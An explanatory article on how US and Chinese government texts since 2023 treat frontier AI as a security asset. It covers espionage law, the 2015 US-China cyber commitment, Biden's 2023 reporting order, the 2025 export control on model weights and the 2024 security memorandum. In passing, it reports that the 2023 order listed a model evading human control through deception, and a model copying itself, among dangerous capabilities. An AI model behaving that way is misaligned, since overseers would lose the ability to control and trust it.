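# Official designations of frontier AI as a national security asset since 2023

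## When states accept that a company may be spied on

Since 2023, the governments of the United States and China have both issued texts that treat the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems as a national security matter. The American texts run from an executive order in October 2023, through a National Security Memorandum in October 2024, to another presidential memorandum in June 2026. The Chinese texts build on a national AI plan from 2017. Most of these systems come from private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in China.

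The US government has long held that a state may spy on foreigners for its own security but may not steal from a foreign company to help a domestic competitor. AI companies have commercial competitors, but once a company's government has called its product a strategic asset, a foreign intelligence service can argue that it is copying the product for defence rather than commercial gain. The strength of that argument depends largely on rules that predate the official texts on AI, and on what people mean by a "legitimate" target.

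### Models, weights and spies

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the best performance of its time. That standard rises, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. Training one can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips, without having paid for the research or the training.

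A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to build it and may lack the right alloys or machinists. Training methods and experimental results are also worth stealing because they help a rival build the next model, and much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads. Some companies publish their weights, which leaves only their methods to steal. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

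Intelligence agencies call gathering information "collection". A collection priority is a state's instruction to its own spies to gather information on a subject abroad. Counterintelligence is work to detect and stop foreign spying. Agencies distinguish signals intelligence, which they get by intercepting communications or breaking into computers, from human intelligence, which they get from people, such as an employee who copies files for money. Some trade secret rules cover only one of these two types.

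A designation is any official text that treats frontier AI as a national security matter. Designations differ considerably in force. A statement, such as a strategy paper, binds nobody. An order to agencies binds officials but not companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one such order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and directs agencies to harden government systems and work with the private sector on security. A binding rule on companies, such as an export licence requirement, carries penalties. The phrase "strategic asset" can appear in any of these texts, so readers can infer little from it alone about what anyone has to do.

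Most designations are decisions by a state to protect its own AI sector from foreign spies. If a president tells counterintelligence officers to warn American laboratories about Chinese hackers, for example, that does not direct anyone to hack Chinese laboratories. Such a direction would take an intelligence collection priority, which states seldom publish.

### Four meanings of "legitimate target"

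In the law of war, a legitimate target is something an army may attack. Nobody means that when they ask whether a company is fair game for spies in peacetime. They may mean any of four other things:

- International law does not forbid the spying.
- The spying state's own rules allow it.
- It falls outside the commitment on business secrets that the United States and China made in September 2015.
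- The victim's government accepts it as ordinary espionage, however hard it tries to stop it.

The answers can differ for the same theft. A theft might follow the internal rules of the agency that carried it out and still outrage the victim's government. Another might break no international rule but breach the 2015 commitment, because that commitment covers fewer states and is stricter than general international law.

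None of the four makes the spying legal where it happens. The domestic law of the target state usually prohibits cyber espionage, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, published by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign government. A hacker or bribed engineer within reach of the victim's police can go to prison even if the purpose is respectable. "Legitimate" describes how states treat each other over the theft, and it does not give the thief a legal defence.

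### What American agencies may take from foreign companies

The American rule took its modern form after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence service, gave journalists thousands of classified documents. *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Buchan, 2016) lists the Brazilian oil firm Petrobras among the alleged targets of NSA spying, alongside heads of government and aid organisations. The US government was then accusing China of plundering American businesses, and it needed to explain why its own interest in an oil company was different.

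Section 1 of Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama signed on 17 January 2014, allowed US agencies to collect foreign private commercial information or trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies. They could not collect it to give American companies and business sectors a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, certain economic purposes, such as identifying sanctions violations or a government's influence over a firm, did not count as competitive advantage.

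The trade-secret clause in section 1 of the 2014 directive is no longer in force, though people still cite the directive as the American rule. On 7 October 2022 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), which revoked everything in the directive except sections 3 and 6 and a classified annex. Section 3 covers how senior officials weigh the value of signals intelligence against the risks of gathering it, and section 6 contains general provisions.

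The competitive-advantage rule survived because Biden signed a replacement the same day, Executive Order 14086, the White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). The current rule, in section 2(b)(ii)(B), bars agencies from gathering "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" to give American companies or industries a competitive advantage in business. Agencies may gather it only to protect the national security of the United States, its allies or its partners. The wording is close to the 2014 version, without the footnote.

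Whether the clause lets an agency spy on a company depends on why the agency wants the information. The clause does not exempt private companies, and its phrase "foreign private commercial information" would be pointless if it did. Suppose the NSA wants the design files of a foreign drone maker. The clause permits the theft if the aim is to learn how the drones navigate so that American forces can jam them, but forbids it if the aim is to help an American manufacturer undercut the foreign one. The case is harder if the agency passes the design to an American defence contractor, which then builds better drones for the army and also sells a civilian version. That commercial benefit does not seem to break the clause if the agency collected the design for a real security purpose. The clause also does not define "national security", which leaves a good deal to the judgement of the officials who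 apply it.

Collection that passes the trade-secret test must also serve at least one of twelve listed objectives, several of which can apply to a company. Agencies may study entities that a foreign government controls or that act on its behalf, and foreign organisations that pose "a current or potential threat" to the security of the United States or its allies. They may also collect to protect against foreign military capabilities or cyber threats. Technological rivalry as such is not on the list, but the President may add objectives, and may keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

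Spying on a company must also serve an approved intelligence priority. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, ranks these priorities in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework and presents it regularly to the President. Before each presentation, a civil liberties officer must assess whether each priority advances a listed objective and whether it is likely to lead to forbidden collection, including collection for commercial advantage. If the Director disagrees with the officer, the Director must show the President both views. Agencies must also find that a specific operation is necessary to advance a priority, keep it as narrow as feasible, and first consider less intrusive sources, including public ones. The requirement to consider public sources somewhat limits spying on a company that publishes most of its research.

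The order has two large limits. First, it covers only signals intelligence, so its trade-secret clause does not govern an American officer who recruits an engineer inside a foreign company. Second, it is a president's instruction to the executive branch, so a later president can withdraw it with a signature, as Biden did with most of Obama's directive. While in force, it does bind the staff who collect the intelligence. An internal policy that the NSA (2023) issued in June of that year implements both the order and the accompanying memorandum as "binding policy guidance".

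The order very probably still stands in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. It was part of the agreement behind the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on 19 November that the framework was still running, with more than 3,700 participating organisations, and that officials on both sides were defending it. A French member of parliament has a challenge pending before the EU's highest court, partly over safeguards on American bulk collection. US officials would be unlikely to defend the framework while dropping an order it depends on. The United States also has a commercial reason to keep the order as long as the framework lasts.

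### The commitment of September 2015

The agreement with China came out of a long quarrel about hacking. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report tying a Shanghai unit of China's People's Liberation Army to intrusions at nearly 150 companies in 20 sectors. Within weeks, China had responded angrily and the United States had a new strategy against trade-secret theft, according to an article from the American Society of International Law, ASIL (2013). By 16 September 2015, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama was calling China's alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

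The two presidents announced their understanding on 25 September. In the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two countries agree that neither government will conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. Most importantly, the commitment covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

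The promise in that sentence has three limits. It binds governments, and covers private hackers only when a government knowingly supports them. It covers only theft by cyber means, not a bribed employee copying files to a memory stick. Most importantly, it covers only theft intended to help companies. A government that steals a company's secrets to equip its armed forces or assess a threat has not broken the promise as written, and an outsider who finds a stolen file on a military server can rarely prove whether the original aim was military or commercial. But the promise does cover theft to help foreign firms, because it refers to "companies or commercial sectors" without specifying their nationality.

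Enforcement was weak because the commitment appeared in parallel lists of outcomes rather than a treaty, and it carried no penalty. The two sides set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that was to meet twice a year. The dialogue's stated task was to review how promptly and how well each side answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity, which did not include ruling on whether a theft broke the promise.

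The presidents described the promise slightly differently at their joint news conference. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama spoke of theft "for commercial advantage" and added that the United States does not engage in economic cyber espionage for commercial gain. Xi said through an interpreter that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties". He did not specify a purpose for the theft, and he presented the promise as part of a joint fight against cyber crime. Read alone, Xi's version is broader because it would also cover theft for military ends.

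The written Chinese text does include the qualifier about intent. Item 48 of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has the same sentence as the American fact sheet. On paper, then, Beijing accepted that stealing business secrets to help companies is a distinct kind of wrong. In item 11(6) of the same list, both countries affirm that states should not misappropriate intellectual property to give their companies a competitive advantage. That sentence is not limited to cyber means, so on its face it also covers theft through a bribed employee. But its wording is softer, because the two sides "affirm" what states "should not" do, while item 48 records an agreement about what neither government will do.

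Neither item contains the other half of the American position, that spying for security is acceptable. China had rejected that idea the year before. In May 2014, in remarks that Buchan quotes, China declared that the NSA had "flagrantly breached international laws" and that the whole world should condemn the agency's conduct. Much of the NSA's surveillance targeted governments and security subjects, which is the kind of spying that Washington considers normal. Buchan advises treating the Chinese protest with some scepticism, given the Mandiant report. That is fair as a comment on Chinese practice, though the protest is still evidence of China's stated position. China has agreed to a ban on commercial theft, but it has not conceded in those statements that a security purpose excuses other spying.

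### What international law leaves open

No treaty deals with peacetime espionage. The usual starting point is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), in which a group of legal experts set out how they believe existing law applies to cyber operations. It binds no state, but governments and scholars often cite it. Its Rule 32, as quoted by the CCDCOE, says that peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", although the method might. For example, if spies damage a power station's computers to read its files, the damage may be unlawful. Most of the experts thought that calling an operation espionage does not excuse otherwise illegal conduct, but a minority thought it sometimes does.

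The prevailing opinion, according to the CCDCOE, is that customary international law does not ban economic cyber espionage. The Tallinn experts saw no distinction in general international law between spying on companies and spying on anyone else. States have tried to create such a distinction. The G20 group of large economies addressed the subject in November 2015, and the G7 did so in 2016, but a UN expert group left economic espionage out of its 2015 list of norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Lawyers disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects a company's secrets from foreign spies. It is also unclear whether the company could sue the spying state in a domestic court or under an investment treaty.

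The main dispute concerns sovereignty, a state's right to exclusive authority over its own territory. States dispute whether a foreign agency violates American or Chinese sovereignty if it copies files from a server in Virginia or Hangzhou and damages nothing. The United States holds that this is not a violation in itself. In March 2020 Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, said that international law "does not prohibit espionage per se", even where it involves some physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory. He noted that no treaty bans it and that many states practise it. In 2021 the United States added that the lack of an absolute ban is perhaps clearest where a remote operation has little or no effect in the other country. Copying a file fits that description well because it leaves the original in place.

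Buchan reaches the opposite conclusion, granting that no rule addresses espionage by name but applying the general rule against violating another state's sovereignty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending warships into Albanian waters to collect evidence of mine-laying. On Buchan's reading, the unauthorised entry was enough to violate sovereignty, even without damage. Computer networks run on cables and servers located in some state's territory, so Buchan argues that a state that breaks into them has entered that territory without permission. A private company's server has the same protection as a ministry's, and the protection belongs to the state where the server is located.

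On this argument, all cyber espionage that intrudes on another state's infrastructure is unlawful, including when the target is a company. Unlike the American order and the 2015 commitment, the argument does not distinguish between commercial and security purposes, so it treats stealing a trade secret to prepare for war as no more lawful than stealing it to help a carmaker.

The argument is weakest in its evidence that states see it that way. Buchan relies in part on reactions to Snowden, especially that of President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil, who cancelled a visit to Washington and told the UN General Assembly that the American spying breached international law. Her legal charge was unusually explicit, and other reactions were vaguer. France said it could not accept such behaviour "from partners and allies", which Buchan concedes is hardly a statement about the law. States that object to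 being spied on also keep spying themselves, and an international custom requires consistent practice as well as objections.

Buchan's argument also offers less protection when the data is stored in a third country. If a company keeps its files on a server abroad, the state hosting the server can complain that its territory was violated, but the company's home state cannot. The home state must rely instead on the rule against intervention in its affairs. That rule suits a government's own confidential papers better than commercial information, and it is usually read as requiring coercion, which secretly copying a file does not involve.

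Opinion among states has shifted somewhat since 2017. The CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)* records Austria's view that cyber espionage inside a state's territory may violate its sovereignty, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations". Just Security, an American law journal, called this a clear departure from states' usual treatment of the subject. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued the contrary, and most published national positions don't address it. The African Union has also rejected the Tallinn experts' approach, and Terry argues in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that this makes it much harder to maintain that merely copying data from foreign servers is lawful. The prevailing view is still that there is no general ban on cyber espionage, but that view is less secure than it was, and a state that wants to call the theft of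 a company's files illegal can now cite the Austrian and African Union positions in support.

The absence of a ban does not give states a right to spy. A state that is spied on may prosecute the agents it catches, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, and the spying state cannot object that it was legally entitled to spy.

### When the victim calls it fair

The remaining sense of "legitimate" depends on how the state that lost the information reacts. The best-known case is the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on US federal employees. In 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. These were the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. Few records would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for people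 to recruit or blackmail.

American officials named China as the chief suspect, but some spoke of the theft almost with admiration. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a conference in June 2015 that one had to salute the Chinese for it, and that American agencies would not have hesitated given the same chance. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, called the records a legitimate target for a foreign intelligence service and said the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect them. China did not use this defence, and in December 2015 its state news agency, Xinhua, described the theft as a criminal case rather than a state operation.

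The CCDCOE lists the same theft as a real-world example in *Cyber espionage against government departments*, one of its legal scenarios. Clapper and Hayden reacted as they did because the stolen files were government records that bore directly on intelligence work. According to *Cyber red flags*, a paper from the European technology policy institute interface, affected states may largely accept political cyber espionage in peacetime, while operations that disrupt or coerce raise much harder questions about how to respond. The paper's example of more aggressive conduct is Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American critical infrastructure.

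Acceptance of this kind is more a matter of tone than of policy. The United States still tightened its defences, and no official gave China permission to do it again. The acceptance also depended on who was hacked. Clapper's salute and Obama's "act of aggression" came less than three months apart, and both concerned hacking that American officials attributed to China, but Clapper was talking about a government agency's files and Obama about companies' trade secrets.

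## US rules for the largest models and their weights, October 2023 to May 2025

Before October 2023, American law treated a company's model weights much like any other trade secret. The Biden administration then singled out the largest models twice, first with an executive order that required companies to report on them and then with an export rule that covered their weights. By mid-May 2025, the Trump administration had abandoned both.

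### The reporting order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Most of the order concerns subjects such as consumer protection, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI, but Section 4.2 concerns "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is an export-control term for things with both civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many purposes.

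To meet the definition, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. That makes sense if theft is the worry, because a thief who has the weights can remove safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can.

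A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also set a temporary numerical test. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

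To impose duties on companies as well as agencies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives the President powers over industry for the sake of national defence, including the power to demand information. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days. Companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model, or that showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed about:

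- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and what physical and cyber security protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

The order asked about possession of model weights as well as ownership. A company may own a model but store its weights in a cloud provider's data centre or give a copy to a business partner. For counterintelligence, a list of who holds copies is more useful than the owner's name, since a spy can steal any copy.

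Anyone who acquired or held a large enough cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The testing duty applied even before the government had written guidance on how to test. Until then, companies had to hand over any results they already had on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

Section 4.2(a) required companies to report how they protected their model weights, but it set no minimum standard of security. A company with poor protection could comply by describing it accurately, and the order gave the Commerce Department no power to make the company improve it. Having to report their security to the government still gave companies some reason to guard their weights better.

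The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Act to obtain information from developers, including safety test results. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well the companies were protecting their weights. That month the department also proposed a rule that the order had requested under separate emergency powers. It would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in malicious hacking. In September 2024 the department proposed making the developers' reports a permanent quarterly requirement, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

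President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's AI order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. The 2023 order had also called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security. Biden (2024) issued it a year later as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

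### Counting to 10^26

The figure of 10^26 remained in US rules for a few months after the order ended because the export rule of January 2025 also used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued that rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule includes a short derivation of how to count training operations.

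Take a single layer of a network with N weights. To pass one piece of data through it, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the layer to find out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many, or 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

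In a language model, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) processed during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38% of the 10^26 threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with a model of the same size.

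Developers have passed the threshold since Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations to train. Developers seldom publish this figure for the leading models of 2026, but the Bureau wrote in January 2025 that the computing power behind the largest models was growing by several multiples a year. If it only tripled each year, successors to a mid-2024 model on Llama's scale would take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and 3.4 × 10^26 in 2026. So a threshold that probably covered no existing model when Biden signed the order would very likely cover most frontier models now.

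The Bureau based the threshold on training operations because they are a reasonable proxy for performance and because developers set a computing budget before they start. A company therefore knows in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold, which it would not know if the test were based on the finished model's capabilities. The Bureau started at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little, while government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

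The amount of computing used in training becomes a worse proxy for capability as training methods improve. The Bureau observed that closed developers had proprietary techniques that produced more capability from the same amount of computing. A company with good enough techniques could therefore build a dangerous model while staying under the threshold. The Bureau said only that it would consider better measures as they became available.

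### The export rule of January 2025

The Bureau issued the export rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. Its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than Biden's order, so it remained in place after the order was revoked. Much of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covered the unpublished parameters of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

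A company needed a licence to send such weights out of the United States or to move them between or within foreign countries. The rule generally exempted transfers to companies based in the United States or in 18 listed allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could also keep the weights in most other countries if the site met security conditions. The exemption never covered sites in Macau or in a group of embargoed countries that includes China. For other recipients, the Bureau would apply a presumption of refusal to licence applications.

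Singapore was not on the list, but an American laboratory could have stored its weights there without a licence to serve Asian customers, provided it used its own data centre and the data centre was secure enough. To sell a copy to a Singaporean company, it would have had to apply for a licence, and would probably have been refused. The same company could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule restricted copies of the weights and put no new restrictions on remote access.

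The Bureau also claimed authority over some weights made without American help. It had found that many foreign developers were training advanced models on chips produced with American technology. The rule applied US export law to closed weights above the threshold, wherever they were produced, if the equipment used to train them included certain controlled chips or servers.

A technical note addressed the use of distillation to get around the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses its outputs to train a second model with another 2 × 10^25. If more than a tenth of the second model's training operations used unpublished data from the first, the company had to add the first model's training operations to the second model's total. The second model would then count as at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the company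 would need permission to export it.

The Bureau justified such strict treatment largely by the risk of theft. It wrote that an advanced model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part most worth stealing. A thief could send copies "anywhere in the world instantaneously", and a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full abilities permanently. The Bureau thought sending weights abroad added some risk of theft even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country.

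Export licensing does not stop hackers from stealing weights, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also set security conditions for data centres abroad. Operators had to keep weights on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. They also had to monitor how fast information could leave through every connection to the weights, and cap the rate at what the connection needed for its legitimate purpose. If weights could leak through a connection in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface.

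That is a demanding test. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Someone copying it at 51 kilobytes a second, far slower than a home internet connection, would have all of it in six months.

The conditions covered staff as well as computers. Operators could not give unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. They also had to do extra vetting of people who had worked for companies from those countries, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal.

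The rule was much looser inside the United States. American export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens on American soil. The rule waived the new licence requirement for employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places, so a laboratory could let a foreign engineer work with its most advanced weights without asking the Bureau. This spared the laboratories, which depend on foreign researchers, a great deal of paperwork, but it left the companies mostly responsible for managing the risk of a bribed or coerced employee.

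### Why published weights were exempt

Because the rule exempted open weights, a company that needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them without permission for everyone, including the Chinese army. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, stressed that the rule did not restrict publication "in any way".

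The Bureau exempted published weights partly because US export rules generally do not cover published information. It also argued that the exemption posed little risk at the time. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It weighed that small risk against the benefits to safety researchers, who need access to a model's weights to study it closely, and to small companies such as the makers of translation software. It cited a July 2024 report on open models from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which noted that companies including Meta, Google and Mistral had published weights, though not always for their most advanced models.

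The Bureau presented this as a judgement "for now", and it would have become harder to defend as open models improved. The rule allowed for this by dropping closed models from the category if training them took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when they could download a better one.

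That reasoning holds for theft, but it means the rule protected a lead over freely available models rather than keeping any particular ability out of foreign hands. If open models had caught up completely, the category would have covered almost nothing, however dangerous the models had become.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and data centres had until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May, the Bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, so no company ever had to apply for a 4E091 licence. The Bureau also told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

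The Bureau said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Its objections mainly concerned the limits on chips. The Bureau did not argue that model weights were unsuitable for export control, and in 2026 the government returned to the idea with controls on named models.

It is less clear whether the Bureau ever completed the withdrawal. It promised to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement rule later. The Federal Register's record of the original rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links it to an item in the government's 2025 regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but an agenda item is only a plan. As of July 2026, the record did not show that the Bureau had carried out this plan, though a rule's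 record need not list a later notice that cancels it.

If the Bureau never published a notice, entry 4E091 could remain in the regulations while officials decline to apply it, and a later administration could try to revive it without writing a new rule. Either way, the Bureau has not enforced the 2025 weight control on companies since May 2025.

### A company's file as a security item

The 2023 order used a national defence statute to require companies to report who held their models' weights and how the weights were protected. The 2025 rule put model weights on an export control list. Under both measures, developers kept their weights and could still run their models, sell access to them or publish them.

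Entry 4E091 on that list was formally justified on grounds of regional stability and anti-terrorism. The Bureau did not use the list's separate national security ground for weights, but it wrote that the control was necessary to protect US national security. It said access to the weights could help hostile actors pursue military uses, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. If a model was large enough and its weights were secret, the weights were controlled even if a private company had trained it for office work and customer service, with no military customer or government contract.

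## The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

While the 2023 order and the January 2025 export rule put duties on companies, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, put duties on his own officials. It runs to nearly 40 pages, in which *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts more than 80 assignments for agencies. Many of the assignments concern how the government should buy, test and use AI. Section 3.2, about a page long, concerns foreign spies.

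US officials said that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired the memorandum (NSM-25), according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive build-up of American arms, but grants that the comparison is imperfect because NSM-25 calls for no such build-up. On the day of the release, Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, told an audience of officers and officials that AI was unlike most of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years, in part because private companies, not the government, were leading its development (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

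### What section 3.2 orders

The section opens with Biden's finding that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI work for "their national security goals". In standard American intelligence usage, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, though Biden did not say whether he was using the phrase in that sense. The public text gives no evidence for the finding, but it lists methods that competitors have used: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking.

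The motive matters because both the American competitive-advantage rule and the 2015 commitment with China condemn theft meant to help companies. Biden mentioned that foreign states also support their own AI industries, but he gave security as their purpose for taking American work. Although he did not excuse that aim, a foreign intelligence service accused of stealing a model for commercial gain could quote the US government's own account of why states want such models.

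Sam Howell reached a similar view of the chip industry in *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of line-by-line comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Howell wrote that commercial interests largely drove Chinese espionage against chip companies in the past, but that China's wish to become self-reliant in technology probably matters more now. Howell cites a rise in lawsuits over stolen intellectual property since the United States tightened its export controls, and chip companies' reports of unprecedented attempts at theft. This is decent evidence that theft has increased, but weak evidence of the thieves' purpose.

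The memorandum follows this finding with a policy to "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". The government would protect the AI intellectual property of industry, civil society and universities, along with related infrastructure, from foreign intelligence threats, and would help these organisations where necessary. This is a protective designation, and it covers property that the government does not own, such as a university's unpublished training data or OpenAI's model weights.

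Biden then gave officials two tasks with deadlines. The staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the country's intelligence priorities, including the framework that ranks topics for intelligence collection. They were to recommend changes to help agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to the American "AI ecosystem" and to closely related sectors such as chip design. A topic's rank affects how much attention agencies give it. If the framework ranked the theft of aircraft designs well above the theft of AI models, for example, the reviewers could recommend closing the gap.

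For the other task, the Director's office had 180 days to work with several departments to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A node might be a chip factory in Taiwan or a large data centre in Virginia. Agencies then had to keep reducing the risks, using their existing legal powers.

Michael Depp of CNAS thought this problem had received too little attention because so much of the supply chain runs through allied countries, even though bad weather or sabotage could still stop production there. Shaw said that studying the supply chain more closely could also help the United States and its allies exploit their own advantages in it, as Biden had tried to do with export controls.

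The last part of section 3.2 deals with methods that involve no theft in the ordinary sense, such as requiring a foreign company to share its technology or store its data locally as a condition of doing business in a country. Biden called these "gray-zone methods". In response, he directed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider, "as appropriate", whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary information about training techniques, algorithms, hardware or other insights into building powerful AI.

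This instruction could affect a company more directly than anything else in section 3.2. R Street, a free-market think tank, described it as a regulatory mechanism for banning harmful transactions, and Shaw expected it to make AI deals more likely to be blocked. The instruction told CFIUS what to look for in deals the committee could already review, but did not give it authority over any new kind of deal. A start-up seeking money from a foreign fund might get harder questions about who would see its code, while a laboratory with no foreign investors would be unaffected.

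### Frontier models and critical technical artifacts

Section 7 defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. Unlike the 2023 order and the 2025 export rule, it sets no threshold for the number of operations used in training. A model's status depends on how it performs relative to its competitors, so it can drop out of the category without changing. This definition works well enough in instructions to officials, who can use their judgement, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

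The definition also does not require any particular nationality or ownership, so a capable enough Chinese model would meet it. Section 3.2, which covers protection against spies, does not use the term. It applies to the wider "AI ecosystem", which the memorandum does not define, so no official had to decide whether a company's model was capable enough to qualify for protection.

The memorandum introduces the term "critical technical artifact" for information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities" if anyone but the developer had it. Under current methods, model weights qualify, and training data and code sometimes do. Other artifacts could qualify if the methods change.

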